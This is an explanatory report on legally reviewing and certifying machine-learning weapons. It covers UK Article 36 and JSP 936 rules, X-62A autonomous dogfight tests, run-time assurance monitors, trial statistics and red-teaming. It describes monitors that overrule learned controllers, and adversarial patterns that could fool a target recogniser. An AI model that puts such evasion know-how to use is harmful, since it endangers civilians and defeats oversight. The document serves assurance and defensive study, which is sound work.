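A lawyer can judge many weapons largely from their design. For example, drawings and a few test firings will show whether a bullet expands in the body. But engineers cannot tell from an image recogniser's code whether it will mistake a lorry for a tank. They have to run it on many examples and count the mistakes. The reviewer therefore has to judge performance as well as design, by asking what the test images contained and how closely they resembled the places where troops will use the weapon, and legal training does not prepare anyone to do this alone.

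The UK Ministry of Defence accepts much of this in its own rules for AI, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024). It concedes that explaining an individual decision by a learning system may be impossible, and relies on testing instead. It also says that AI cannot be expected to work reliably outside its "operational design domain", the declared range of conditions in which a system is meant to work, and may make errors even inside it. A legal approval based on test results therefore covers only the conditions that were tested.

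*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that the Article 36 duty should apply again if engineers retrain a system after its legal review, or if it keeps learning in the field, because the reviewed system is no longer the one in use. In 2016, the UK Ministry of Defence had already promised a further review after "any change" in a system's use or capability, which, read strictly, includes every retraining.

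The Lords committee asked the government to show Parliament that it could review weapons that keep learning after deployment, and to set thresholds for a new review. *Proceed in Harmony* (Drone Wars, 2024) reports that the ministry agreed that the Article 36 process would need to be adapted, and that weapons might need retesting when their environment changes. JSP 936, which the ministry published nine months later, requires legal advice at the start of an AI project and at "any relevant stages", but sets no threshold for a new weapon review.

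### Three remedies and one retrained recogniser

The tank-hunting munition from the earlier sections shows what such a threshold would have to do. Suppose British lawyers have approved it for use against tanks in open desert. The enemy then hides its tanks under camouflage nets, and the munition misses most of them. Engineers retrain the recogniser on thousands of pictures of netted tanks, after which the munition finds most of them.

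The engineers also check for false alarms, using pictures of 10,000 vehicles that are not tanks, including 500 lorries with canvas covers. The invented figures below show how many of these vehicles each version wrongly classifies as tanks.

| Version | 9,500 uncovered vehicles | 500 covered lorries | All 10,000 vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 95 (1%) | 5 (1%) | 100 (1%) |
| After retraining | 38 (0.4%) | 60 (12%) | 98 (0.98%) |

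The overall error rate has fallen slightly and still meets the original limit of one in a hundred. But the software has learned to associate draped cloth with tanks, and is now twelve times as likely to mistake a covered lorry for one. If 50 covered lorries carrying families crossed the search area, the new version would flag six on average, whereas the old version would flag one about half the time or less.

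**Staged reviews** alone would not catch this, because the munition passed all three stages before the retraining. They could still help indirectly, because a lawyer involved from Initial Gate could insist that engineers report errors separately for each kind of civilian vehicle. The table above would then be available when needed.

**Conditions written into the approval** work well when the army changes where or how it uses a weapon, provided commanders obey them. Here the army is still hunting tanks in open desert, so it meets the conditions even though the weapon now behaves differently. The lawyers could prevent this by approving only one numbered version of the software. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a similar measure, a registry that records whether a system's model is fixed or versioned, and under which a system loses its authorisation after an unauthorised learning update.

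**Triggering a fresh review** for every change would catch the retrained recogniser, but it could overwhelm a small office. If the ministry had 20 such systems and updated each one monthly, the lawyers would face 240 reviews a year. If each review needed two signatures, each of the three lawyers would have to sign 160 times. They would probably start signing updates with little scrutiny and could miss the one that mattered.

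A trigger based on the overall error rate would miss the problem, because that rate improved. A better trigger would send the update back to the lawyers if errors rose noticeably for any group of people or objects that the law protects, or if the software gained a new type of target or a new environment. Engineers could run the same tests after each retraining and pass on only the updates that met one of these conditions, which would leave the lawyers time to examine those properly.

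This trigger still depends on the test pictures. If the engineers had included only five covered lorries, the new version would have had about a 53% chance (0.88⁵) of classifying all five correctly, in which case the trigger would not have fired. It also would not have fired if nobody had counted covered lorries as a separate group. Field reports therefore have to supplement the tests, and a new kind of mistake in use should lead to a review even if the software has not changed.

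A recogniser that keeps learning during operations is even harder to review, because there may be no stable version to test. The lawyers would have to approve limits on what it may learn or refuse to let it learn in the field. Refusal seems the better default for a weapon until engineers can show that such limits hold.

### JSP 936 through the lifecycle

JSP 936 calls for much of the testing that a legal reviewer would need. A Joint Service Publication sets rules for all of British defence, and this one distinguishes between what staff "must" do and what they "should" do. The ministry issued it internally in 2024, then published Part 1 that November. Part 2 is guidance, and the ministry has not made its toolkit for assessing ethical risk generally available.

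The UK Ministry of Defence does not list acceptable and unacceptable systems, because it holds that compliance depends on how a system does something rather than what it does. It considers it unlikely, but possible, that an idea for a system could never be carried out responsibly. The table gives the ministry's main compulsory requirements, with an example of what each could mean for the munition.

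| Stage | What project teams must do | Example for the munition |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Include steps for meeting the ministry's ethical principles | Decide who will examine reports of false alarms |
| Requirements | Analyse the hazards that AI introduces and describe the operating context | List the civilian vehicles that use the desert roads |
| Design | Protect against the failures found in the hazard analysis | Make the munition break off if its camera is obscured |
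| Data | Keep separate data for training, testing and verification, and record where it came from | Verify with pictures the recogniser has never seen |
| Model | Supply information on assumptions, known errors and weaknesses | Tell users about mistakes with covered lorries |
| Verification and validation | Test across the operational design domain, including its edges, and show safe behaviour outside it | Fly at dusk, in dust and over a village |
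| Use | Monitor the surroundings and the system's performance | Notice when the fighting moves to farmland |
| Modification | Test both existing and new behaviour after an update | Check for new false alarms as well as netted tanks |

The last row is most relevant to the retrained recogniser. Engineers call the check on existing behaviour regression testing. It guards against "catastrophic forgetting", in which a system loses an ability when it learns something new. Thorough testing would probably expose the problem with the covered lorries. But the ministry doesn't connect a bad test result to the legal review, so someone on the project has to realise that the lawyers need to see it.

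In ordinary software, engineers can trace each requirement to the lines of code that fulfil it. The ministry admits that this is often not possible in machine learning, because the behaviour comes from the training data. It therefore requires teams to show that the algorithm and the data together meet the intent of the requirement. This is a sensible substitute but weaker than inspecting code, because engineers can only test a trained model's behaviour on a sample of cases.

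The publication recommends some important safeguards but does not require them. Plans "should" explain how engineers will control a system that learns while in use, and a large or ethically risky project "should" have an ethics manager and a source of independent ethics assurance. The ministry describes the whole publication as an "ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were still in development. It tells teams that cannot yet comply to understand the risk and plan how to comply.

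### Risk ratings and approvals

Teams assess ethical risk at the start of a project and again when a material change in scope or outputs affects the risk. They combine the likelihood of harm with its impact to give each use of AI one of five ratings, which determine who must approve it:

- **Critical or severe:** the Second Permanent Under Secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or exceptionally a minister.
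- **Major:** a body that oversees the whole of defence, such as the committee that approves large investments.
- **Moderate or minor:** the organisation running the project, such as the Army, which may delegate the decision further down.

A project can therefore go to a minister because of its ethical risk even if it is too cheap to reach one under the ordinary spending rules. This matters for weapons such as small drones, which may cost little but still do serious harm.

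The rating's weakness is that it measures "residual risk", the risk that remains if all the safeguards work as intended. Suppose the munition's team judges the danger to civilians severe without safeguards, but moderate once it counts the operator's ability to abort. The Army could then approve the weapon on its own. If enemy jamming cuts the radio link, the abort command stops working and the risk is severe again, but nobody senior has accepted it. The ministry could avoid this by having teams report both ratings and sending any weapon with a large gap between them to a more senior approver.

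The ministry says that AI with "kinetic effects", which includes weapons, merits special attention. But it requires referral to its central AI policy unit only when the ethical risk is serious enough that the top of the department should own it. So the people who want the system still judge its risk first, much as an American military service first decides whether its own weapon is exempt.

The ministry is firmer about systems already in service. If one behaves outside acceptable bounds, staff must take it out of use until someone at the right level has reviewed it. This rule clearly justifies withdrawing the munition after a strike on a lorry, provided staff have monitored it closely enough to know what happened.

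### The officers responsible for AI

Each main defence organisation must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, or RAISO, who ensures that every AI project in the organisation has proper assurance. When a system passes from its developers to its users, the receiving organisation's RAISO must understand and accept the risk. The RAISO must also be satisfied that AI from abroad meets British policy. Each organisation's board sends the Second Permanent Under Secretary an annual statement of ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence.

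Seventeen organisations had nominated a RAISO by October 2025, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025). They include the Army, the Navy, the Air Force, the main equipment-buying agency, the Hydrographic Office and the ministry's police. The ministry published the list of organisations but not the officers' names.

The UK Ministry of Defence calls the RAISO role "strategic and facilitative". RAISOs do not test or certify systems, and they are not responsible for assuring any particular system or for its deployment in operations. Local project leaders, known as Senior Responsible Owners, manage most risks and pass the larger ones upwards.

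This division of labour is practical, since one senior officer could not examine every algorithm in the Army. But it can leave unclear who is accountable for the retrained recogniser. The engineers tested it, the project leader accepted the results, the RAISO ensured that a process existed, and the lawyers approved the earlier version. After a strike on a lorry, each could say they had done their duty. JSP 936 requires teams to analyse how they divide tasks between people and AI so that no "accountability gap" arises, and to state who is ultimately accountable for each agreed use. The strongest safeguard would be for that statement to name the person who accepted this particular version of the software. This would establish who has to answer to the ministry, but not whether anyone is guilty of a crime.

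### How the rules have worked so far

*Laying the Groundwork* is the best public evidence on JSP 936 in practice, but it is the ministry's summary of what its own organisations reported. It describes the work as at a "formative stage". Over half the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, and some had built the new rules into their existing checks. A few said they were not yet using AI. In every statement, the RAISO identified the supply of suitably qualified and experienced staff as the greatest difficulty.

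The ministry did not say how many projects had each risk rating, and it described no project that was stopped or sent back. This may mean that teams fix problems early, or that the checks rarely change or stop a project. The ministry also reported that it was still turning broad policy into usable guidance for particular military uses. Such guidance matters most for weapons because their risks vary so much with the setting.

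Outside assessments point to similar gaps. In a June 2026 paper, Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow analysed the requirements of JSP 936 and found eight areas of difficulty, including managing evidence and the interaction between people and AI, according to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*. They consider the rules a sound foundation, but think better methods and more capable organisations are still needed.

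CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) notes that the ministry requires monitoring and continuing assurance but has not turned these duties into concrete contract terms. Its standard contracts cover patents and technical drawings, but were not written for training data or model weights, the numbers that a model learns. If the manufacturer kept the training data, the ministry might be unable to find out why the munition's recogniser had begun to confuse lorries with tanks, or to correct it without the manufacturer's help.

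The same CSIS brief says that in April 2026 the ministry opened a three-month purchasing route for software, AI and off-the-shelf equipment. Contracts worth more than £20 million had previously taken an average of 6.5 years to award. A lawyer who used to follow a weapon for years may now have weeks to review it, though faster purchasing need not make reviews worse. The ministry has also launched the AI Model Arena, which tests models in realistic missions and against hostile interference. CSIS wants the arena made permanent and connected to monitoring after deployment, which would give reviewers evidence quickly enough for the shorter schedule.

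The ministry promised to review JSP 936 at least every two years, so a review was due by November 2026. It appears not to have published a later version of Part 1 by early December. Officials were already considering a wider refresh of the policy a year earlier, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025). The law firm Burges Salmon describes a practitioner's handbook that the Defence AI Centre has issued to help teams apply the rules.

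Ministers and defence chiefs have since pressed for speed. In an open letter, *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (UK Ministry of Defence, 2026), they told staff to be bold and announced a taskforce whose aims include swarms of AI-enabled uncrewed systems. They also promised to develop the legal and ethical framework and to explore ways of rapidly evaluating any model from any supplier, but they did not mention Article 36 reviews. Swarms will make that promise harder to keep, because machines that act together can behave in ways that tests of a single machine do not reveal.

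### Can a state review itself in secret?

The main criticism of the British system is that the ministry buys the weapons, employs the lawyers who review them and keeps the results to itself. Nobody outside the ministry can check whether the lawyers asked for the right tests or whether a project ignored their conditions. The Lords committee warned that secrecy "must not be used to sidestep accountability". The UK Government replied that it would share suitable information about classified programmes with Parliament through "appropriate mechanisms".

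The ministry has a good reason for keeping some of the evidence secret. A reviewer needs to know exactly when the recogniser fails, including how often it finds tanks under each type of camouflage net, but an enemy could use the same figures to choose a net. An outside body with no security clearance could not see them, so giving it the work would make the review more open but much less useful.

This reason does not cover everything the ministry withholds. The ministry could publish how many weapons its lawyers review each year, how many they approve with conditions and how many they reject. It could also publish its rule for when a software update needs a fresh legal review. None of this would help an enemy evade the weapons.

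States can also compare review methods without revealing their weapons. In 2015 Britain hosted the first international forum on weapon reviews, where fourteen states discussed their procedures, partly in open sessions with academics and industry. Article 36 binds more than 170 states, but published counts of those known to have a regular review procedure have usually been about twenty or fewer. Sharing methods could help most states learn how to do a review at all, which would be a considerable improvement, but it does much less to show that a particular review was honest or competent.

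Other countries offer partial answers. Australia also relies on lawyers in its defence department, but it explained its review procedure in papers for the Geneva talks in 2018 and 2019. The papers describe the review as part of a wider "system of control" that includes training and rules for using the weapon. In Sweden, a standing delegation appointed by the government does the review, and its members have included doctors and engineers as well as lawyers and officers. The Swedish model suits learning software better, because someone who understands error rates helps make the decision instead of only briefing the lawyer.

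Britain could get some of the same benefit by giving a few outside experts security clearance to examine a sample of completed reviews. Its AI ethics panel already includes academics, people from industry and the director of Article 36, a campaign group named after the treaty provision. But the panel advises mainly on policy and does not approve weapons. At its December 2025 meeting, the first since February, members asked the UK Ministry of Defence for more frequent meetings.

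## Testing and certifying machine-learning software: the X-62A aircraft

American officials and British lawyers both depend on test results to judge a weapon that contains machine-learning software. One of the fullest public records of such tests comes from the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 fighter modified to imitate the handling of other aircraft. From 2022 to 2024, machine-learning software flew it in mock combat over Edwards Air Force Base in California, with a pilot aboard to take over if anything went wrong.

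The flights were part of Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) began in 2019. DARPA chose dogfighting, or combat between aircraft close enough to see each other, as a hard problem for developing software that pilots could trust. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, quotes the school's chief test pilot, Bill Gray, as saying that every lesson from the flights applies to any task an autonomous system might have. His claim is plausible for lessons about keeping an aircraft above a minimum height, but much less plausible for recognising a lawful target.

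### From simulation to a full-size jet

The developers trained their programs, called agents, by reinforcement learning, in which an agent fights simulated battles and adjusts itself to improve its score. In August 2020 one agent beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023).

Shield AI, one of the companies involved, describes in *Autonomy for the World* how it prepared its agents for flight. The agents fought millions of simulated dogfights a day, and the best faced steadily stronger opponents. Engineers then ran the software on real aircraft hardware before it flew. Shield AI expected an agent to win more than 90% of the fights it started with the advantage, and to lose fewer than 10% of those it started at a disadvantage.

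DARPA had planned to fly smaller aircraft next, but it skipped that stage and saved a year or more. The Air Force Research Laboratory counted 12 test flights between 1 and 16 December 2022, shared between ACE and the laboratory's own programme on longer-range combat. The opponents and weapons were simulated. Engineers could swap one programme's software for the other's in minutes, and the laboratory's team could fly a revised agent within hours.

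DARPA reported some differences from the simulations but no major problems. Shield AI also found differences. During early flights, pilots noticed that its agent closed on an opponent too aggressively before a gunshot. They suggested a rule that tied closing speed to distance, and the engineers added it to the agent's training.

The team made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023 and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, an average of nearly 5,000 lines per flight, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024). In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a real F-16 flown by a human pilot. The two crews started with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to offensive ones, and finished with nose-to-nose passes in which the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

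### What the dogfights tested

If the jets were closing at 1,200 miles per hour, they were just over a second apart at their nearest point. Safety pilots could disengage the agent at any time, and Kohler reports that they never had to during the dogfights. But a person needs much of that second to notice a problem and react, so the team also relied on an automatic safety system in the aircraft.

The agents had to obey safety rules and combat rules. The safety rules covered the aircraft's physical limits and collisions with the ground or other aircraft. The combat rules covered training restrictions, the zones in which an agent could use its simulated weapons, and clear lines of fire. According to Shield AI, an exercise would end if, for example, an aircraft flew below 10,000 feet or came within 1,000 feet of another aircraft. The school's commandant, Colonel James Valpiani, told The Debrief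 that the agents had not violated any training rules.

In May 2024 an agent flew the X-62A, carrying Air Force secretary Frank Kendall, against a crewed F-16. An Associated Press report in Fortune (2024) describes the two aircraft racing "within 1,000 feet of each other", which is at or below Shield AI's minimum distance. The figure may be rounded, or the minimum may have differed on that flight.

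Officials refused to publish how many fights the agents won. Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* reports that ACE's manager, Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, argued that the question missed much of what the team had tested. This is fair, because an agent can win by flying dangerously. However, officials also did not say how often the agents came close to breaking each rule. An agent that never flew near the altitude floor would never break that rule, so outsiders cannot tell how thoroughly the flights tested it.

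The dogfights did not test whether software can find or identify a target. Human operators locked on to the opponent while the agent flew, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*. TWZ's *X-62A Toting Infrared Search And Track Pod Used Its AI ‘Brain’* notes that the X-62A and the F-16 also exchanged data throughout, so the agent did not have to find an aircraft that was trying to hide. According to *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the X-62A still lacked real-world sensors, contested environments, uncooperative adversaries and any mission other than air-to-air combat.

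ACE therefore produced good evidence that machine-learning software can fly a fighter aggressively without breaking rules that instruments can check, but this did not lead to certification. Valpiani said in April 2024 that neither military nor civil aviation had a way to certify an aircraft flown by machine learning.

### Flight tests in 2026

The Test Pilot School filled one of these gaps in early 2026. In a project called HAVE HEAT, an agent used live data from an infrared sensor to steer the X-62A towards a crewed T-38 training jet. This time the software itself locked on to the target. Lockheed Martin (2026), which supplied the sensor and the agent, reported 27 intercepts in eight flights. The target was a known aircraft on a test range, so the flights did not test whether the software could tell an enemy from an airliner.

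The US Air Force has also begun firing missiles from its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that will fly alongside piloted fighters. In July 2026 one of them, Anduril's YFQ-44A, fired an air-to-air missile over the Mojave Desert at a "digital target". The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* describes a gradual approach, in which the aircraft first carried inert weapons and engineers then checked its data link with the missile. Anduril told TWZ that its software received the target's track and an operator then ordered the aircraft to attack.

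In October a pilot in an F-22 directed a YFQ-44A from the air (Singsit, 2026, *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*). General Atomics' YFQ-42A then fired its first missile (Rogoway, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*). The Air Force has ordered both types into production and wants at least 500 by 2032. Turkey and Australia have also test-fired missiles from their own drones.

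The Air Force says that a human operator will always decide whether to release a weapon. If the operator also selects the target, these aircraft are semi-autonomous weapons under US policy. In December 2023, however, Kendall had said, "If a human being is in the loop, you will lose," arguing that the best pilot needs a few tenths of a second to act and that software is far faster. An operator may have time to approve a long-range missile shot but has much less time in a dogfight, where commanders will therefore feel the most pressure to let software decide. The published flight tests provide almost no evidence about whether the software could identify the right target.

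### How run-time assurance works

Nobody can inspect a learned controller line by line and show that it will never dive into the ground. Run-time assurance avoids the need to do so, by letting a simpler system overrule it. The process repeats many times a second:

1. The complex controller, such as a dogfighting agent, proposes a command.
2. A monitor reads the aircraft's position, speed and direction, and predicts whether the aircraft could still recover safely.
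3. A switching rule passes the command on if there is enough margin, and otherwise hands control to a backup.
4. The backup controller flies a simple manoeuvre that engineers have already verified, such as levelling the wings and pulling up. The complex controller regains control once the danger has passed.

The monitor has to predict, because an aircraft that has already reached its altitude floor in a dive will go through it. Suppose the floor is 10,000 feet, the backup takes half a second to respond, and pulling up then slows the descent by 64 feet per second every second. A jet descending at *v* feet per second will lose this much height before it levels off:

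height lost = 0.5*v* + *v*² / 128

At 300 feet per second, the aircraft loses about 850 feet, so the backup must take over by 10,850 feet. At 600 feet per second, it loses about 3,110 feet, so the backup must take over by 13,110 feet. The calculation needs only speed, altitude and some basic physics, and engineers can check it thoroughly without knowing why the agent chose to dive.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a smoother version on the X-62A in September 2024. Their system, Guardrails, simulates its backup manoeuvre, a level turn through 180 degrees, from the aircraft's present state and finds the smallest safety margin along the way. It then blends two commands:

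command sent = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command

The weight λ is close to 0 when the margin is large and rises to 1 as the margin disappears. A pilot notices nothing when far from any limit, but gradually loses control over movement towards a limit as it gets closer.

In these flights, the guardrails constrained a human pilot, not an AI agent. The pilot tried to break through an altitude floor of 18,700 feet, a ceiling of 22,700 feet and a geographic boundary. In fourteen tests over five flights, the aircraft stayed within all three limits. The measured g-force did exceed its limit of 4 g by fractions of a g, because the aircraft's controls responded in a more complicated way than the engineers had modeled.

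Singletary and colleagues acknowledge this dependence on the model, which treats the jet as a single point and ignores wind. The mathematical guarantee holds for the real aircraft only if it is similar enough to the modelled one. The jet also lost speed rapidly in some tests, which Guardrails did not prevent because it had no rule about speed loss. An earlier paper, *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), describes a similar monitor used over a neural network, but only in a simulation of the X-62A. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* reports that in April 2026 the school flew an outside developer's agent and tested stronger rules for keeping autonomous aircraft within limits set by their users.

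For certification, the main attraction is that engineers can change the agent without changing the monitor. If the monitor and backup work whatever the agent does, the evidence that they work remains valid after the agent is updated. The Air Force Research Laboratory credits the X-62A's safety system with making its quick updates possible.

### Why no simple monitor can recognise a civilian

No instrument can measure whether a person is a civilian the way an altimeter measures altitude. A camera records shape, clothing and movement, but a person's status often depends on events the camera did not record. A man carrying a long tube could be a soldier with a rocket launcher or a farmer with an irrigation pipe, and a soldier who has just surrendered may look much as he did a minute earlier.

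A monitor for this rule would have to make the same classification as the weapon's recogniser, so in practice it would be a second recogniser, probably also a learned one. Engineers could not verify it any more easily than the first. It could still catch some errors, but if both were trained on similar pictures, they might misclassify the same pipe as a launcher. This kind of shared fault also matters in the Patriot shootdowns of 2003.

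Engineers might instead make the weapon break off its attack whenever the recogniser's confidence falls below, say, 99%. This would stop some doubtful attacks, but the confidence score comes from the same network and can be high for objects unlike anything in the training data. The retrained recogniser that mistook canvas-covered lorries for tanks might have given some of them very high confidence scores.

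For a loitering munition, knowing when to use the backup is harder than providing one. The munition can usually just break off its attack, whereas a jet in trouble needs a manoeuvre that keeps it flying.

Run-time assurance can still make such a weapon safer. A monitor can enforce the map boundary and the time limit, and can keep the weapon away from the coordinates of known hospitals. A commander can then reduce the danger to civilians by confining the weapon to a small area of empty desert, a limit that engineers can verify. Within that area, what the weapon attacks still depends on the recogniser. Judgments of proportionality are even harder to assure. Assaad and Dorsey (2025) write in *Designing Lawful Military AI* that developers rarely build safeguards for proportionality and that doing so is arguably impossible.

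### How many trials are enough

Without a proof or a reliable monitor, engineers have to test the recogniser and count its failures. Suppose each trial is a pass or a fail, the true chance of failure is *p*, and the trials are independent, so that one result doesn't affect another. The chance of *n* passes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To have 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, engineers need so many passes that a weapon with failure rate *p* would manage them no more than 5% of the time:

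(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

For a failure rate of 1 in 100, this gives 299 trials without a failure, and for 1 in 1,000, 2,995. The number is approximately 3 divided by the failure rate, *p*.

The table applies the same formula to the published X-62A results. Lockheed Martin reported only the number of intercepts for HAVE HEAT, so that calculation is based on the assumption that every attempt succeeded. For Guardrails, all fourteen tests are counted as successes despite the small g-force overshoots, as Singletary and colleagues did.

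| Trials without a failure | Failure rate that 95% confidence rules out |
|---|---|
| 14 (Guardrails, 2024) | above 19% |
| 27 (HAVE HEAT, 2026) | above 10.5% |
| 299 | above 1% |
| 2,995 | above 0.1% |

A system that fails one time in ten could therefore still complete 27 clean intercepts. At the HAVE HEAT rate of 27 intercepts in eight flights, 299 intercepts would take about 89 flights, and 2,995 would take almost 900. Even the 1% standard is not very strict for a weapon used in large numbers. If an army launched 10,000 munitions, a failure rate just under 1% could still mean nearly 100 wrongful attacks.

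One failure makes the task considerably harder. Engineers then have to include the chance of exactly one failure in the calculation:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

For a failure rate of 1 in 100, the number of trials rises from 299 to 473. The engineers also need to choose the number beforehand. If they plan 299 trials, see one failure and then extend the test to 473, the weapon gets two chances to pass, and the probability of approving one that fails 1 time in 100 rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

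The engineers will probably want to find the cause of the failure and fix it. That is good engineering, but the fixed weapon is a new version that the earlier trials did not cover.

### When the numbers stop applying

The formula assumes that the trials are independent and represent the conditions of use. Repeated runs on one range can easily violate the first assumption. If 300 trials consist of 30 different scenes, each flown ten times with almost identical results, they may provide little more evidence than 30 independent trials. Thirty trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above 9.5%.

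A change of terrain violates the second assumption. The tank-hunting munition from earlier sections might pass 299 independent trials in the desert without ever being tested in farmland. Testers can add farmland, snow and towns, but each setting needs enough trials of its own, and each can combine with different weather, times of day and levels of civilian traffic. Assaad and Dorsey consider it almost impossible to assemble a dataset that covers every aspect of a battlefield, partly because civilians keep moving through it.

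An enemy is a greater problem because they can choose the conditions. Suppose a pattern of painted stripes makes the recogniser mistake a bus for a tank every time, and the pattern appears by chance in one trial in 1,000. The chance that it appears in none of 299 trials is 0.999²⁹⁹, or about 74%. The weapon would probably pass, and its true failure rate in random trials, about 0.1%, would be well below 1%. But an enemy who discovered the pattern could paint it on every bus in the area. The failure rate for those buses would be 100%, even though the software had not changed and the test results were correct.

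Random trials cannot measure this danger, because the enemy does not choose its pattern at random. So no number of ordinary trials can provide the confidence against "adaptive adversaries" that the U.S. Department of Defense requires.

Software updates can reset the count. If engineers change only the radio and can show that nothing in the recogniser depends on it, the old recognition trials still count. But retraining the recogniser can introduce new mistakes, as it did with the covered lorries. Regression tests on recorded images would reveal some of these mistakes with little effort, but running the full 299 fresh trials after every monthly update would mean 3,588 trials a year.

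Changing the software quickly made ACE productive as research, but it weakens the results as evidence for certification. Because the software changed so many times over 21 flights, and several developers' agents took turns, the flights can't be counted as 21 trials of one system. This didn't matter much for ACE, which was not trying to certify an agent, but it would matter for a weapon whose makers advertised daily updates.

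A new use, like new software, can make earlier tests inadequate. Assaad and Dorsey point out that operators later repurposed Project Maven's video analysis for targeting. Tests of how well the system sorted video would not have shown how well it supported decisions to attack.

### What simulation and red teams add

Simulation makes it practical to run large numbers of trials. A million runs without a failure would give 95% confidence that the failure rate in the simulator is below about 3 in a million. But those runs sample simulated deserts, vehicles and a simulated camera, so the figure applies to the real world only to the extent that the simulator matches it. Shield AI concluded from its own flights that simulation does not match reality one-to-one.

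Engineers can therefore use simulation to certify that software behaves as intended in the simulated conditions, and to find where to look for trouble. They then use flight tests to measure how wrong the simulator is. In Have Remy, an X-62A project, agents tried to evade missiles. According to Aerospace America, the researchers wanted to know whether their method let agents cope with the move from simulation to flight, and they agreed that it did. They did not judge the agents on whether they avoided every missile, which was impossible in some scenarios.

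The remaining gap is largest in disorderly conditions. Under a newer programme, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements, DARPA plans to study several agents flying together with incomplete information, as well as "concept drift", in which real conditions come to differ from the data an agent learned from. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* lists these as challenges for the coming years. It also notes that the X-62A is too slow and expensive a test aircraft to support plans for more than a thousand uncrewed jets, so developers will have to rely heavily on simulation.

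Red-team testing, in which a group deliberately tries to make a system fail, accounts for an enemy's actions better than random trials do. The Guardrails pilots did this when they attacked the altitude floor, and the simulated opponents that the ACE agents fought played a similar part. For the munition, a red team would try paint, decoys, nets and jamming. The team should also have a copy of the software, because an enemy may recover one from an unexploded munition.

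A red team that finds the striped bus has proved that the system has a weakness, one that random testing would probably have missed. If the team finds nothing, the engineers know only that these people, with this much time and money, did not succeed. Nobody can convert that result into a failure rate, because the team searched for failures instead of drawing its trials at random. A certificate can record who attacked the system, what they tried and for how long, so that an official can judge whether a real enemy is likely to do better.

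### What a proof about a neural network covers

A test covers one input, while a formal proof covers every input in a defined set. A very small invented recogniser shows how this works. It has two inputs between 0 and 1, which measure how much part of an object looks like a gun barrel (*b*) and how much its sides look like tracks (*t*). It calculates:

*z* = max(0, *b* + *t* − 1)

*s* = 2*z* − 0.5

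The software labels the object a tank if *s* is above zero. For one picture, *b* is 0.9 and *t* is 0.8, so *z* is 0.7 and *s* is 0.9. Suppose dust could change either input by up to 0.1. Then *b* is at least 0.8 and *t* is at least 0.7, so *z* and *s* are both at least 0.5. The label therefore stays the same for every possible combination of inputs, and nobody has to test them one by one. If dust could change each input by up to 0.25, *z* could fall to 0.2 and *s* to −0.1, so the proof would fail.

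A real recogniser may have hundreds of thousands of pixels as inputs and many thousands of steps like the one that produces *z*. Each step is either "off", when its result is zero, or "on". If 300 steps could be either on or off, there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, a number with 91 digits. Verification tools calculate limits for many combinations at once, as in the example, instead of checking each one. But these limits usually become looser as a network grows, and a tool may then fail to prove a true statement.

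Faster computers would help with that, but not with the harder problem of deciding what to prove. The usual property is robustness, which means that small changes to a picture do not change its label. If the recogniser mislabels a covered lorry as a tank, a robustness proof may establish that it will keep making the same mistake when light dust slightly changes the picture.

It would be useful to prove that the software labels every picture of a lorry "lorry". The proof would need an exact mathematical definition of all possible pictures of lorries, and engineers use machine learning because nobody can write one. For "civilian", the definition would also have to include facts that are not in the picture.

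Proof works much better for systems with few, measurable inputs. Researchers have proved properties of small networks that use distances, angles and speeds to advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. The Guardrails theorem similarly concerns altitude and position, and its assumptions are explicit enough for a pilot or engineer to question. Even for flying, though, the Department of Defense said the ACE team had tested its agents "in advance of formal verification methods for AI-based autonomy", DefenseScoop reported.

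### The assurance case

Since each method covers only part of the problem, engineers often combine them in an assurance case, a structured argument that leads from evidence to a claim about safety. For the munition, the main claim might be that version 7 of the software, used in open desert, will attack something other than a tank in fewer than 1 in 100 attacks. Four smaller claims could support it:

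- **The munition stays inside its box.** The evidence is a proof about the boundary monitor, plus flights in which testers tried to drive the munition out.
- **The recogniser is accurate enough.** The evidence is 299 independent trials of version 7 without a wrongful attack.
- **The trials resemble the place of use.** The evidence is a survey of the vehicles that cross the desert, including those with canvas covers.
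- **An enemy cannot easily fool it.** The evidence is a report from a red team that had the software.

Writing the argument out like this shows where it is weak. The first claim rests on physics and is the strongest. The second is sound only if the third is true, and a survey of last year's traffic cannot establish what refugees will be driving next month. The fourth depends on how a red team compares with an enemy nobody has faced yet. An assurance case lets an approving official see which parts are proof, which are statistics and which are judgment, though it does not make the evidence stronger.

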